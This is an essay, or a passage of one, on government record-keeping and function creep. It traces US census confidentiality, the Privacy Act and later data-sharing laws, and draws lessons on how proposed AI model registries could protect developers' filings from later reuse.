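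An essay published by the AI Now Institute objects to treating function creep as an exception. It calls creep "the modus operandi of algorithmic systems" because the ability to take on new functions is one of their main features. This seems too strong for a list of ten companies and their addresses, which has few other uses, but it is a sensible warning for anyone designing a registry with more fields.

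### Gallagher's premises

In the August 1966 speech to the House that Kraus quotes, Gallagher predicted "pressure" to put "more and more information on individuals" into the computers. He was worried about what the center would hold as well as how officials would use it. His argument depends on three premises:

1. Stored records attract new uses.
2. Each new use is cheap, because the government has already paid to collect the records.
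3. The people who agreed to the first use have no say in the next.

The argument gets stronger the longer officials keep the records. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that some agency gets permission to use the records for a new purpose. Over 20 years, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the registrar deletes each filing after two years, the chance that a new use will affect any particular filing is only about 10%. The 5% is invented, and real pressure comes in bursts, so these figures are only illustrative.

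Someone who accepts all three premises could still want the registry. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, describes a choice between refusing a measure that seems fairly good because it might lead to one you strongly oppose, and taking its benefits while trusting that the country will avoid the later one. For example, a legislature that would never pay to search every house for guns might vote to confiscate them once gun registration has given it a list of owners. This could happen without anyone changing their mind about guns, because the list makes confiscation cheaper. Whether to refuse the list depends on how likely a vote to confiscate is and how much good the list would do in the meantime.

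### Census records in wartime

The US census is a good test of the argument because the government promised confidentiality early and many agencies wanted the records. In 1910 President Taft proclaimed that nobody could be harmed by answering. During the First World War, officials argued that the proclamation lacked the force of law, and they used the 1910 returns to help prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, used government archives to piece together this history and much of what followed. Congress gave individual answers legal protection in 1929.

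Ten years later the FBI proposed an amendment that would have opened census answers to the intelligence agencies. The census director, William Lane Austin, organised the opposition, and President Roosevelt agreed to drop the bill. Early in 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, proposed a similar amendment that May. The Senate passed it, but a suspicious House committee did not act on it. After Pearl Harbor, Capt suggested adding the clause to a large war powers bill, which Congress passed in March 1942. The act let the Commerce Department give other agencies, for use in the war, any record "now or hereafter in the possession" of the department. The word "now" covered the answers people had given in 1940, when the law still protected them.

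The Census Bureau helped the government imprison Japanese Americans partly by supplying block-by-block counts showing where they lived in California and six other states. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the bureau, explained in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the counts identified nobody but showed which blocks to go to. Under Edgar Dunn's distinction, the counts were the output of a statistical system because they were facts about groups, but they still helped the government imprison people for belonging to one of those groups.

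The bureau also handed over names. In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, whose department included the Secret Service, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the bureau supplied them within seven days. The official reason for the request was that a man on a train to an internment camp had talked about killing the President, but he had done so 17 months before the request and had since been hospitalized with schizophrenia. When Anderson and Seltzer published the documents in 2007, they did not yet know whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list.

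The episode strongly supports Gallagher's second premise. A new census of Washington would have taken months, but the bureau could produce the list in a week. Once the clause was in force, agencies asked for data on businesses too. Anderson and Seltzer counted at least 31 such requests in 96 days.

The first premise needs a small correction because officials can refuse the requests that stored records attract. In 1930 the Attorney General backed the bureau when it declined to give another department a list of women in Rochester, New York, with their occupations. Austin resisted the FBI in 1939. The rule gave way only during a war and under a more compliant director, and the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the bureau itself helped lobby for the change.

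Much of this was not function creep by the test above, because Congress had voted on it. Fordham University reported that Seltzer and Anderson themselves found the bureau had broken no law. But the bureau needed no new authority to provide the block counts, even though nobody had answered the census to help the Army find their neighbours. The release of names was lawful but secret, and the bureau denied it for decades. Koops's word "imperceptibly" therefore describes the bureau's use of the law better than the law itself.

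### Company reports as evidence

Congress let the wartime clause lapse in 1947. The Federal Reports Act, also from 1942, did not lapse. Congress meant it to save businesses from answering the same questions twice, so it let one agency pass confidential reports to another that could itself demand them under threat of criminal penalties. Statistical officials thought this meant sharing among themselves, but the Justice Department thought it qualified because it could seek subpoenas through a grand jury.

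The two readings conflicted in 1957, when petrol prices jumped during the Suez crisis and the Attorney General asked for the Interior Department's petroleum files. These included statistical returns that oil companies had sent voluntarily to the Bureau of Mines. Companies could mark a box on the form to keep their figures confidential from everyone except defence agencies. Interior refused, then gave in that September, although the law had not changed. Justice Department lawyers were soon reading the files as they built a price-fixing case against the companies.

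This was an almost pure case of function creep. Officials had collected the returns to produce statistics, and prosecutors were using them to look for crimes, relying on a disputed reading of an old clause. Raymond Bowman, the official who later told Gallagher that everyone in his field took privacy for granted, tried to stop the transfer in 1958 and failed. One of his staff wrote that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better", because other companies might stop answering surveys. So by the 1966 hearings, Bowman knew from experience that the government could break a promise of confidentiality without changing the law. A judge acquitted the companies in 1960.

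The census had a stronger statute, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, got around it by demanding companies' own copies of their census returns. The Census Bureau had advised companies to keep these copies in case of queries. Ed Goldfield, a Census Bureau official, recalled telling the commission's staff to copy out the census form, put their own name on it and send it to any company they liked. They replied that this would not work. Because the census promised confidentiality, companies expected no harm from it and answered honestly. Their returns were therefore better evidence than answers given to the commission, which would have been like testifying against themselves.

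The St. Regis Paper Company, under investigation for its acquisitions, refused to hand over its copies. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the confidentiality clause bound only Commerce Department officials and did not forbid anyone else to use the information, and that assurances from the President and the bureau could not widen the clause's protection. Justice Hugo Black, one of three dissenters, called this "picayunish haggling" over the scope of a promise. Justice Tom Clark, who wrote for the majority, had told his colleagues that Congress could always amend the statute.

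Ten months later, in October 1962, Congress made the companies' copies immune from legal process and kept them out of court unless the company consented. Before the law passed, the bureau's director had warned that some of the largest companies were missing from a few of its basic statistics. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, had wanted to open the original returns as well as the copies, so that law enforcement would not become "blind man's buff" between departments. The law answers most of his complaint, because it protected a candid document but still let the commission put the same questions to a company in its own name.

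St. Regis got its remedy in ten months, while the wartime release of names stayed hidden for more than sixty years. One critic told the Los Angeles Times that governments tend to use such data against people without the money or lawyers to resist. The 1962 hearings drew dozens of witnesses, including trade associations. Frontier developers would be in St. Regis's position, which makes function creep less dangerous for them than it was for the people whose names were released. A university department with 16 chips, however, would have less support in Congress.

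Even a victory like this may be narrow. The 1962 law covered only census reports. In March 1991 the Justice Department decided that the government's energy statistics agency must give company data to any federal agency that wanted it for official use, including law enforcement. The statistics agency's website still listed this as its policy in 2005.

AI registries differ from the census because officials may properly use a filing to enforce the rules that the registry serves. But developers, like companies answering the census, would worry about anyone else using their filings against them. If a developer tells the registrar frankly where its training data came from, and lawyers for a group of novelists then demand the developer's own copy of the filing, its next account will be much less frank. The census director wanted companies to send in their returns before their lawyers had gone over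 them. A registrar who wants honest reports of failed safety tests needs developers to do the same, and probably needs a clause like the 1962 one to persuade them.

### A published list of later uses

McKernon and colleagues deny that their model registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, the same phrase that Arthur Miller used against the data center in 1967. They then give nine examples of what a registry could support. These include:

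- licensing based on a model's capabilities, uses or training compute;
- tiered access, so that fewer people could use the most powerful models;
- mandatory off-switches for models above some level of capability;
- compulsory impact assessments and outside safety evaluations;
- government audits of particular companies or models.

Elsewhere they mention pauses in development, in extreme cases.

A suspicious reader could see the proposal as a plan for function creep, despite the denial it includes. Each later step would be easier than it is today because the registrar would already have the list, the staff and the contacts. Customers would already be checking that a model was registered, so a legislature could create a licensing system just by letting the registrar refuse registration. Developers would have filed on the understanding that no licence was involved. Congress would never have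 to vote on the whole package, only on a small addition to what already existed.

On a friendlier reading, the change could hardly be imperceptible, because McKernon and colleagues published the list years in advance. They want new rules only where evidence shows a clear need, and they oppose building licensing into the registry now because safety testing is too immature to support it. A legislature would have to pass most of the rules on the list, and developers are rich enough to make their objections heard. Better information might also lead to milder rules, since lawmakers who know little about an industry may regulate all of it.

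The friendlier reading is right about licensing and off-switches. Both would impose new duties, which a registrar could not create by looking at old filings in a new way. Someone who opposes licensing or off-switches has a reason to worry about the registry, but the worry is about what future elections might bring rather than about function creep.

It is less convincing about powers that already exist. McKernon and colleagues say that a registry would also help officials find violations of current laws, such as export controls. Using the filings this way would need no new vote. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic turn off two models within hours. If a safety registrar passed every filing to export-control officials, developers would be supplying evidence for a power that the registry's founding law might not mention. Congress could prevent this by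 listing the laws that officials may use the filings to enforce.

### The Defense Production Act

A legal power can also come to be used for new purposes. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the government direct industry towards military needs, and President Biden's 2023 reporting rules for AI developers relied on it.

According to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), the administration argued that AI threatened national security and that this justified using the Act. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, replied that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made a more careful argument to a House committee in *Chilson Testimony* (2024). He accepted that the President could order much of what the AI order contained, including many efforts to gather information, but he objected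 to using this Act to put new obligations on private companies.

Other critics objected to how long the duty would last. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Representative Nancy Mace said the new powers had "no logical sunset". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, made the same complaint about the Commerce Department's proposed rule, which would have required companies to report indefinitely.

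Most of the disagreement is about what the government can ask in a survey of industrial readiness. It has long used the Act to find out whether factories could meet a military need. Defenders of the order could say that officials can't judge the AI industry's readiness without knowing what its models do and how well companies guard them. But a permanent duty to report safety tests on a commercial product looks more like regulation than a survey. President Trump revoked the order before any court had decided the question.

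The critics had predicted that the government would stretch the Act further, and two years later it nearly did. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reported that in February 2026 defence officials threatened to use the Act to get wider access to Anthropic's technology. An analysis in Lawfare noted that Biden had relied on Title VII, which covers gathering information, while the Pentagon probably had in mind Title I, which lets the government compel companies to act. It called this "an enormous escalation". It also said that Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all, though this would not make every demand lawful.

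So the small use did make the larger one a little easier to defend. The Pentagon probably wouldn't have held back without the precedent, since officials prepared to call an American company a supply-chain risk were willing to make ambitious legal claims. Mace's prediction was also wrong in one respect, because the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. One President had created it without Congress, so the next could end it the same way. A registry with its own statute would last longer, but Congress could write its purpose and limits into the text.

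The public can't judge whether a new use departs from the original purpose unless it knows what that purpose was. Trump's executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which developers disclose information about frontier models and let officials review them before release. An official said the framework was complete by 1 August. Six days later, the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the full text in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). It sued on 1 September, and its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) names the Treasury among the defendants. As long as the text is secret, outsiders would be unable to detect function creep under the framework.

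### China's algorithm registry

China's algorithm registry is the nearest thing to a long-running example. It began with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which video or news story a user sees next. McKernon and colleagues trace it to rules announced in 2021, which the government widened in 2022 and 2023. The registry now also covers algorithms that generate synthetic content and any with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Within ten days of publication, a developer has to report its name, the algorithm's intended field of use and an assessment of its own product.

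This is registration in the ordinary sense, because the product is already public when the filing is due. For chatbots, however, filing has in practice become a request for permission. The 2023 rules on generative AI required a filing and a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, and regulators have treated a successful filing as a condition of launch. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had approved it.

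Critics of registries can fairly cite this as a case where a duty to notify became a power to refuse. The government published each set of rules, so the public could see the coverage widen. The move from filing to approval was harder to see because officials kept calling the process "filing". No legislature had to vote on the move, since the internet regulator and other ministries wrote the rules themselves.

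The case is weak evidence that a registry causes licensing, though. According to McKernon and colleagues, the registry's main purpose is to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion and prevent social disruption. That purpose hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, even though the technology did. A government with that aim would probably have insisted on approving chatbots even without an existing list of recommendation algorithms. A country whose courts can overrule a registrar also has more protection against a registry turning into a licensing system.

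### Reuse in an emergency

A rule against all reuse of registry records would be foolish. Suppose criminals steal a model and use it to attack hospitals overnight. The registrar has the developer's emergency contacts and the locations of clusters that could be running the stolen copy, but officials may legally use those records only to decide which models to test. Few people would want the registrar to wait for Congress to change the law. McKernon and colleagues also expect registries to help governments respond together to unforeseen incidents.

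Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. The economists Hanke and Higgs argued in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (2001) that crises expand the size and scope of government and that many of the changes become permanent. The wartime census clause is a partial exception because it expired. But months later, in late 1947, a federal munitions board asked for confidential census data on manufacturers. After long negotiations, the departments agreed that the bureau would release a company's answers only if the company waived confidentiality. This was a good solution for requests that could wait, and it would work just as well for an AI developer.

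Getting consent would take too long in the attack on the hospitals, so the legislature has to authorise emergency use in advance and say what counts as an emergency. The wording has to be precise. The 1942 clause allowed any use "in connection with the conduct of the war", and the Treasury used it to get mailing lists of department stores, hat shops and shoe shops so it could send them war bond posters. For an AI registry, the law could require evidence that an attack or accident is under way and threatens lives, and could end access after a week unless a judge extends it.

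Somebody outside the agency also needs to know each time officials use the power. The 1942 regulations told agencies to send the Budget Bureau a copy of every statistical request. Just over three months after President Roosevelt issued them, the Bureau's head of statistics wrote to three agencies that had not done so to remind them. The surviving records are so patchy that Anderson and Seltzer had to work from the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. If an agency had regularly told Congress which records it had released, the Census Bureau could not have kept denying for decades that it gave out names.

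The law should also require officials to keep emergency response separate from punishment. When the Supreme Court decided the St. Regis case, the Census Act already let the Commerce Secretary share some population data, as long as nobody used it "to the detriment of the persons to whom such information relates". An AI registry could not copy this rule exactly, because stopping an attack might mean shutting down the developer's model. But the law could let officials use a filing to stop the harm and still require prosecutors to gather evidence separately, as the Federal Trade Commission had to do after 1962. A developer that expected its emergency report to be used against it at trial would consult its lawyers before reporting.

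A new use of registry data that is merely convenient can wait until Congress votes on it. Tax officials might like to see the FRONTIER Act's list of everyone who has held 5% of a private AI company, since some of those people will have made very large gains. If Congress thought this worthwhile, it could open the list to them from the following year, so that companies and shareholders would know about the new use before the next statement was due.

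## Legal safeguards that followed the defeat

In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed that, for every computerised file on individuals, people be told of a new use of their information before they file again. Congress enacted a weaker version a year later. American law has since given its strongest protection to records that officials use only for statistics. An AI registry would hold records for making decisions about named companies, so it would start with much less protection.

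### The 1973 code

The committee advised the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, chaired it. Its members included Arthur Miller, who had attacked the data center in *The Atlantic*, and Robert Gallati, who had described New York's intelligence system to Gallagher's subcommittee. According to their report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare), most members probably felt no urgency at first. They changed their minds while hearing more than 100 witnesses, and proposed a code based on five principles:

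1. Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People must be able to find out what their record contains and how others use it.
3. People must be able to stop anyone from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct their record.
5. Record keepers must make sure the data are reliable enough for the intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

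The consent rule addresses the objection about function creep, and the duty to take precautions addresses the one about breach risk. The rules on secrecy, access and correction only partly address the objection about concentration of power, because they let people dispute what a powerful office has on file but still let the office keep its files.

The code would have covered private organisations as well as government, with criminal penalties and a right to sue for damages. Each record keeper would have had to name one person responsible for the system, log every access, remove out-of-date material from computer-accessible files, and set penalties for staff who punished anyone for exposing an abuse.

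The committee expected record linkage to pose little danger once strong safeguards were in place, and wanted to discourage it until then. It therefore opposed a standard identity number for everyone and wanted to restrict the use of the Social Security number, which EPIC's *The Privacy Act of 1974* describes as the most likely key for joining all of a person's records. In a paper with the same title as the committee's report, Ware (1973) blamed the opportunities for misuse on the concentration of files in one place and access from remote terminals.

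Ware's committee also turned Edgar Dunn's distinction between statistical and intelligence systems into a legal proposal. Dunn had asked Congress to trust the habits of statisticians, but the committee wanted to bind statisticians by law. It sought separate rules for systems used only for statistics and research, and a statute to stop courts and agencies from forcing the release of identifiable records from those systems.

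### The Privacy Act and its largest exception

Kraus treats the Privacy Act as the culmination of the data center debate. The *Privacy Act of 1974* (U.S. Code, 1974) covers federal agencies but not the private organisations that Ware's committee had wanted to include. It applies to any "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or identifying number.

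An agency must publish a notice of each system in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The notice lists the kinds of people and records in the system, the sources, the uses and the official in charge. An employee who wilfully keeps a system without publishing a notice commits a misdemeanour and can be fined up to $5,000. People can read their own records and ask for corrections. If the agency refuses, they can appeal within the agency, attach a statement of disagreement to the file, and go to court.

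The Act also limits the information agencies may keep to what is relevant and necessary for a purpose set by statute or presidential order. They may not record how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person allows it, or the record belongs to an authorised law enforcement activity. This rule would have covered much of what the Army had been collecting in churches and classrooms.

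Under the Privacy Act, an agency generally needs a person's written consent before it gives that person's record to anyone, including another agency. But the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) lists twelve exceptions. For instance, police and prosecutors can obtain a record if the head of their agency asks in writing and specifies the record and the investigation.

The most important exception is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use of a record "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". The agency decides what is compatible. It must publish any new use and give the public 30 days to comment, but it needs no outside approval.

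Suppose a department that pays student grants decides to let immigration officers check its list of addresses. It publishes a notice in the *Federal Register* in January, reads the comments in February and starts sending addresses in March. A student who applied the previous autumn has not consented and has almost certainly not read the notice. A court might reject the new use, but someone would first have to find the notice and sue. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required a real connection between the reason for collecting a record and the reason for disclosing it. Even if the new use is lawful, it would count as function creep by the test above, because a notice written by officials is weaker authority than the statute that created the grants.

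Enforcement depends heavily on such lawsuits. Someone harmed by an intentional or wilful violation can recover actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that actual damages do not include mental distress. The Senate's bill would have created a permanent privacy commission, but the final Act created only a commission to study the subject, which closed in 1977, and left the Office of Management and Budget to guide the agencies. The lack of an independent enforcer became important in 2025 and 2026, when the government set out to join its databases.

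The Act also made some research harder. Without people's consent, an agency may give outside researchers only records that identify nobody, so an economist still could not match one agency's data on incomes with another's data on house values. An exception lets the Census Bureau receive identifiable records for its surveys and related work. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for a National Secure Data Service, in Context* (2021) says that agencies often refused to share data for statistics because no statute clearly allowed it or because they feared the public's reaction.

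### Computer matching and the "national data bank" clause

In 1977 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare began comparing welfare rolls with federal payrolls to find employees who were drawing benefits improperly. Agencies justified such matches as a routine use. Congress responded in 1988 with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, which amended the Privacy Act.

Two agencies that want to match records to check benefits, recover debts or compare federal payrolls now need a written agreement. It must state the legal authority for the match, each data element, the expected savings and the procedures for promptly destroying identifiable results. The agencies must send a copy to Congress and wait 30 days before starting the match. The agreement lasts at most 18 months, with one extension of up to a year if nothing changes, so the agencies must justify the match again at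 least every two and a half years.

A Data Integrity Board in each agency approves the agreements. Its members are senior officials, including the inspector general, who may not chair it. Before an agency stops someone's payments because of a suspicious match, it must in most cases verify the information independently, then notify the person and normally allow 30 days for a reply. These steps address the 1966 complaint that a condensed record could be accurate and still mislead.

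The rules have large gaps. They don't cover matches for statistics, many tax matches, matches for foreign counterintelligence, or matches by police who are already investigating a named person. Each agency's board consists of the agency's own officials, and the Director of the Office of Management and Budget can overrule it.

The 1988 law also provides that nothing in its amendments authorises "a national data bank" that combines, merges or links information on individuals from other agencies' systems. Critics had used that name for Ruggles's center, which they stopped twenty years earlier. The clause only prevents officials from citing the 1988 amendments as permission for such a data bank; it does not ban one. Officials could still create one under some other legal authority, which a later Congress could grant without repealing the clause.

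### Records used only for statistics

Census records have much stronger protection. Title 13 of the U.S. Code, which governs the Census Bureau, forbids staff to use individual answers for anything except statistics, to publish anything that identifies a person or business, or to let anyone but sworn employees see individual reports. A violation can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. The Census Bureau's *Title 13* also reproduces the rule that Congress added after the St. Regis case on companies' own copies of their census reports.

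Other statistical agencies had no such statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of their confidentiality promises had no basis in law. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 gave them a common rule. When an agency collects information under a pledge of confidentiality and solely for statistics, nobody may use it in identifiable form for any other purpose without the respondent's consent.

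Congress re-enacted and extended the law in 2018. *Findings*, the section of the U.S. Code that introduces the law's confidentiality rules, describes the pledge as an assurance that no agency will use the information against the people or organisations that supplied it. Under the penalty clause, an official who wilfully discloses such information faces the same five years in prison and $250,000 fine as a census employee.

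These laws are the best available protection against function creep because they restrict use as well as disclosure. They also protect businesses. However, Congress can change them. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the Attorney General, in terrorism investigations, ask a court for records from federal education surveys, even though respondents had answered under a promise of confidentiality.

An AI registry could not use this protection. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–347* (2002) lists regulation and law enforcement among the "nonstatistical" purposes, along with any other use that affects a particular respondent's rights. A registrar who reads a filing to decide whether a developer has broken a rule is regulating. If the Census Bureau ran a confidential survey of AI chips and published the national total, the law would fully protect the answers, but inspectors could not learn from the survey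 who had the chips.

### A linking service instead of a store

By the 2010s, economists were again complaining that they could not link records held by different agencies. Congress set up the Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking in 2016 and asked it, among other things, whether the government should have a data clearinghouse. The commission took this to mean a facility that would keep records from many agencies permanently and grow with every new link. Carl Kaysen's task force wanted something fairly similar in 1966.

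The commission rejected the idea because of the risk to privacy. Its 2017 report recommended a National Secure Data Service that "should be a service, not a data clearinghouse or warehouse" (quoted in Government Executive's *Commission on Evidence-Based Policy Calls for Interagency Coordination*, 2017). The service would link records temporarily and only for approved statistical projects. Katharine Abraham, who chaired the commission, told Federal News Network that once a project ended, "the linked data file would be destroyed".

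Dunn had argued for something similar in 1965, writing that a center could borrow tapes, run the analysis and return them. The commission's version answers more of the objections because destroying the linked file limits what a thief can steal and prevents later officials from putting the file to a new use. However, the agencies still keep the underlying records, which could be linked again.

The law that followed was less strict than Abraham's description. *National secure data service* (U.S. Code), a section of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, authorises only a demonstration project, with voluntary participation and up to $9 million a year for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. The project must consider using only systems that hide raw data from those who receive the results and block any query not needed to answer an approved question. But the section does not require anyone to destroy linked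 files. The 2018 statistical law, which requires agencies to share data with statistical agencies on request unless another law forbids it, also does not specify how long the recipient may keep the data. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask whether this data-sharing power could lead to a clearinghouse after all.

In 2026 the service is still a demonstration. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the National Science Foundation, manages it under a subcommittee of ten statistical agencies. The center has overseen nearly 40 projects, according to its *Demonstration Projects* page (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics). A January report from America's DataHub Consortium (2026), the partnership that carries out many of the projects, repeats that the service "is not a data warehouse".

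Much of the planned service would help people find data that agencies already publish. The National Science Foundation's *The National Secure Data Service* (2026) describes a chatbot, a panel of experts and a dashboard of how people use government data. Another part, a secure computing environment where approved researchers could link restricted records, would do what the commission asked for. *About the NSDS* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics) describes this environment as a prototype under evaluation. Sixty-one years after Ruggles's report, the government is still testing a general way to make the match he wanted.

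The official case for the service has also shifted. *Legislation and Alignment* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics) presents it as a way to serve the administration's goal of eliminating "data silos", whereas the senators who drafted the Privacy Act regarded the separation of federal records as a protection. The service can reduce silos for researchers without giving officials access to identifiable records, but only as long as the rule limiting it to statistics is kept.

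### Two bans on central registries

Congress has sometimes banned a central record outright instead of relying on rules about its use. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 bars new federal regulations that set up a registry of guns, gun owners or gun sales, or that require dealers to move their sales records to a government facility. Since the late 1970s Congress has also forbidden the federal firearms bureau to spend money on centralising those records. These bans address the slippery-slope worry that Eugene Volokh described by denying officials a list they could use to confiscate guns.

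These safeguards slow police work. When police find a gun at a crime scene, the bureau asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought it, then the wholesaler which dealer bought it, then the dealer for the first buyer's name. If that buyer later sold the gun privately, there may be no further record. Dealers who close must send their files to the bureau, which holds hundreds of millions of these old records, but its staff cannot search them by buyer's name.

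Researchers lose more, because nobody knows how many guns Americans own. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated the number at 393 million in 2017 by combining surveys with production and trade figures. To compare gun ownership between states, researchers often use the share of suicides that involve a gun as a proxy. An anonymous count would answer many of their questions without revealing where the guns are, but one is hard to collect when no agency is allowed to set up the system that would produce it.

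The 1986 act kept the federal register of machine guns, which dates from 1934, but forbade civilians to own any machine gun made after the act took effect. The register now separates the older, lawful guns from the rest. Gun owners who feared that registration would lead to prohibition could therefore point to the one large federal gun register. It is also an example of a narrow register that survived for decades in a country that rejected a general one.

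Congress enacted the ban on student records in 2008, when it renewed the Higher Education Act. Campus Technology's *Bipartisan Report Advocates Use of Data to Improve Government, Including Education* (2017) describes it as a limit on data collection, meant to keep the federal government from building a database of all students. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Bipartisan Report* explains that the ban left applicants unable to find out how students like them had done at a particular college, or whether the degree had paid for itself. The Education Department already had detailed records on students who received federal aid, including income and the amount borrowed, but its figures for whole colleges left out part-time and transfer students.

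Opponents of lifting the ban feared data breaches and the use of the records by police or immigration officials. The ban drew more comments than any other subject before the evidence commission, and two thirds of them opposed lifting it. The commission nonetheless advised Congress to consider repealing such bans and relying on the statistical confidentiality law.

The ban also did not prevent a central file. The National Student Clearinghouse, a private nonprofit that colleges founded in 1993, now holds enrolment records for nearly all American college students. The Privacy Act does not apply to its own files, although other privacy laws do. A ban on a government registry of AI models might likewise leave the most complete list with a private firm, whose records would be subject to fewer public rules.

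### The register of company owners

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 is the closest recent American parallel to the ownership statements in the FRONTIER Act. Congress wanted to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies, so it required about 32 million small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. Each company had to name everyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, and provide their birth dates, addresses and copies of their identity documents.

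The public could not see the register. Federal investigators could search it for authorised purposes, state and local police needed a court's permission, and banks needed the customer's consent. The original statute also let Treasury staff use it for tax administration. Anyone who knowingly disclosed or misused the information faced up to five years in prison.

These limits addressed concerns about breaches and function creep fairly well, but they did not save the register. Small businesses complained of the burden, and in March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled that Congress had no power to demand the reports. A year later the Treasury used its power under the act to exempt all companies formed in the United States and all American owners. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to file. Investigators can get some of the same names from banks, but they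 have to know which bank to ask.

The act exempted most companies with more than 20 full-time American employees and over $5 million in sales, because they were unlikely to be shells. The largest AI developers would have been exempt. An AI registry would cover large companies and leave out small ones, so it would avoid the complaint that contributed most to the failure of the owners' register. Its coverage could still shrink in the same way if its statute let officials exempt whole classes of developers.

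### What protects an AI developer

The Privacy Act would do very little to help a company that files with an AI registry. The Act protects an "individual", meaning an American citizen or permanent resident, so it covers neither the company nor a foreign engineer on a temporary visa.

The Privacy Act may not cover the shareholders and contacts whom the FRONTIER Act would require developers to name. The Privacy Act applies only if an agency retrieves records by a person's name or number, and a registrar would normally look up the company. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), a federal appeals court considered technology companies' grant applications, which listed contact people. The department could have searched for those people by name, but the court held that the applications would be a system of records only if the department made a practice of doing so.

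A developer would have to rely on other laws. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business data, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. But it applies only to disclosures "not authorized by law", so a valid regulation can permit a disclosure that the act would otherwise forbid. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue under the act, though they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

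Freedom-of-information law lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this easier, holding that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Training methods would usually qualify, but a list of owners might not if the developer had already named them in public. Under the *Chrysler* decision, the exemption permits an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to, so only some other law can stop an agency that wants to publish.

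A registry statute could supply that law. Ware's committee advised making a confidentiality rule specific enough to qualify for the separate exemption for records that another statute protects. Statutes enacted since 2009 must also cite that exemption expressly. If an AI registry statute omits the citation, its confidentiality clause may not protect the registry's records from a request by a journalist or competitor.

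All these laws deal mainly with the public. They offer a developer little protection against another department that wants to read its filing, which was the danger in the Suez oil case. That protection has to come from the registry's own confidentiality clause, and existing clauses vary widely.

The Defense Production Act, on which the 2023 reporting rule relied, forbids officials to disclose information that a company has asked them to keep confidential. An official who violates this ban can go to prison for a year. However, the President can lift the protection by deciding that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defence. In a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the President would decide whether to keep a company's secrets while also commanding the department that wants to use them.

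The EU's AI Act is the most careful of the four. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their task, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. These duties address the risks of both breaches and function creep, and an authority that holds less data also has less power to abuse. The Act makes exceptions for public and national security and for criminal proceedings, so a developer can't be sure that prosecutors will never read what it told the AI Office.

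California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but lets the Office of Emergency Services send them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sending a report, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. California has little control over how federal officials use a report once they receive it.

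From 2027 the office must also publish an anonymous, aggregate summary of incidents each year. Aggregation hides identities well in a census of millions, but poorly in an industry with so few large developers. If only two companies reported incidents in a year, each would know that the entries it hadn't submitted were its rival's.

New York modelled much of its RAISE Act on California's law. The state's general freedom-of-information law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. A safety report could easily meet that test. An ownership statement is harder to withhold on those grounds, because a competitor gains little from knowing who holds 5% of a company, even if the shareholder would strongly prefer to keep the stake private.

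None of the four laws includes an equivalent of the 1962 rule that protects companies' own copies of their census forms. Lawyers who cannot get an incident report from officials in Sacramento or Brussels can therefore still ask a court to order the developer to produce its copy.

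## Linking separate records without a central database

Confidentiality rules usually protect one file at a time, but an official who can compare several files may learn more than any one of them contains. Jack Star made this point about the federal government in *Look* magazine in June 1968, while officials were still considering the National Data Center. As Kraus summarises the article, many data banks already existed, with little regulation of who could use them. Because agencies could match files with one another, the country had a data center in practice, whether or not anyone officially built one.

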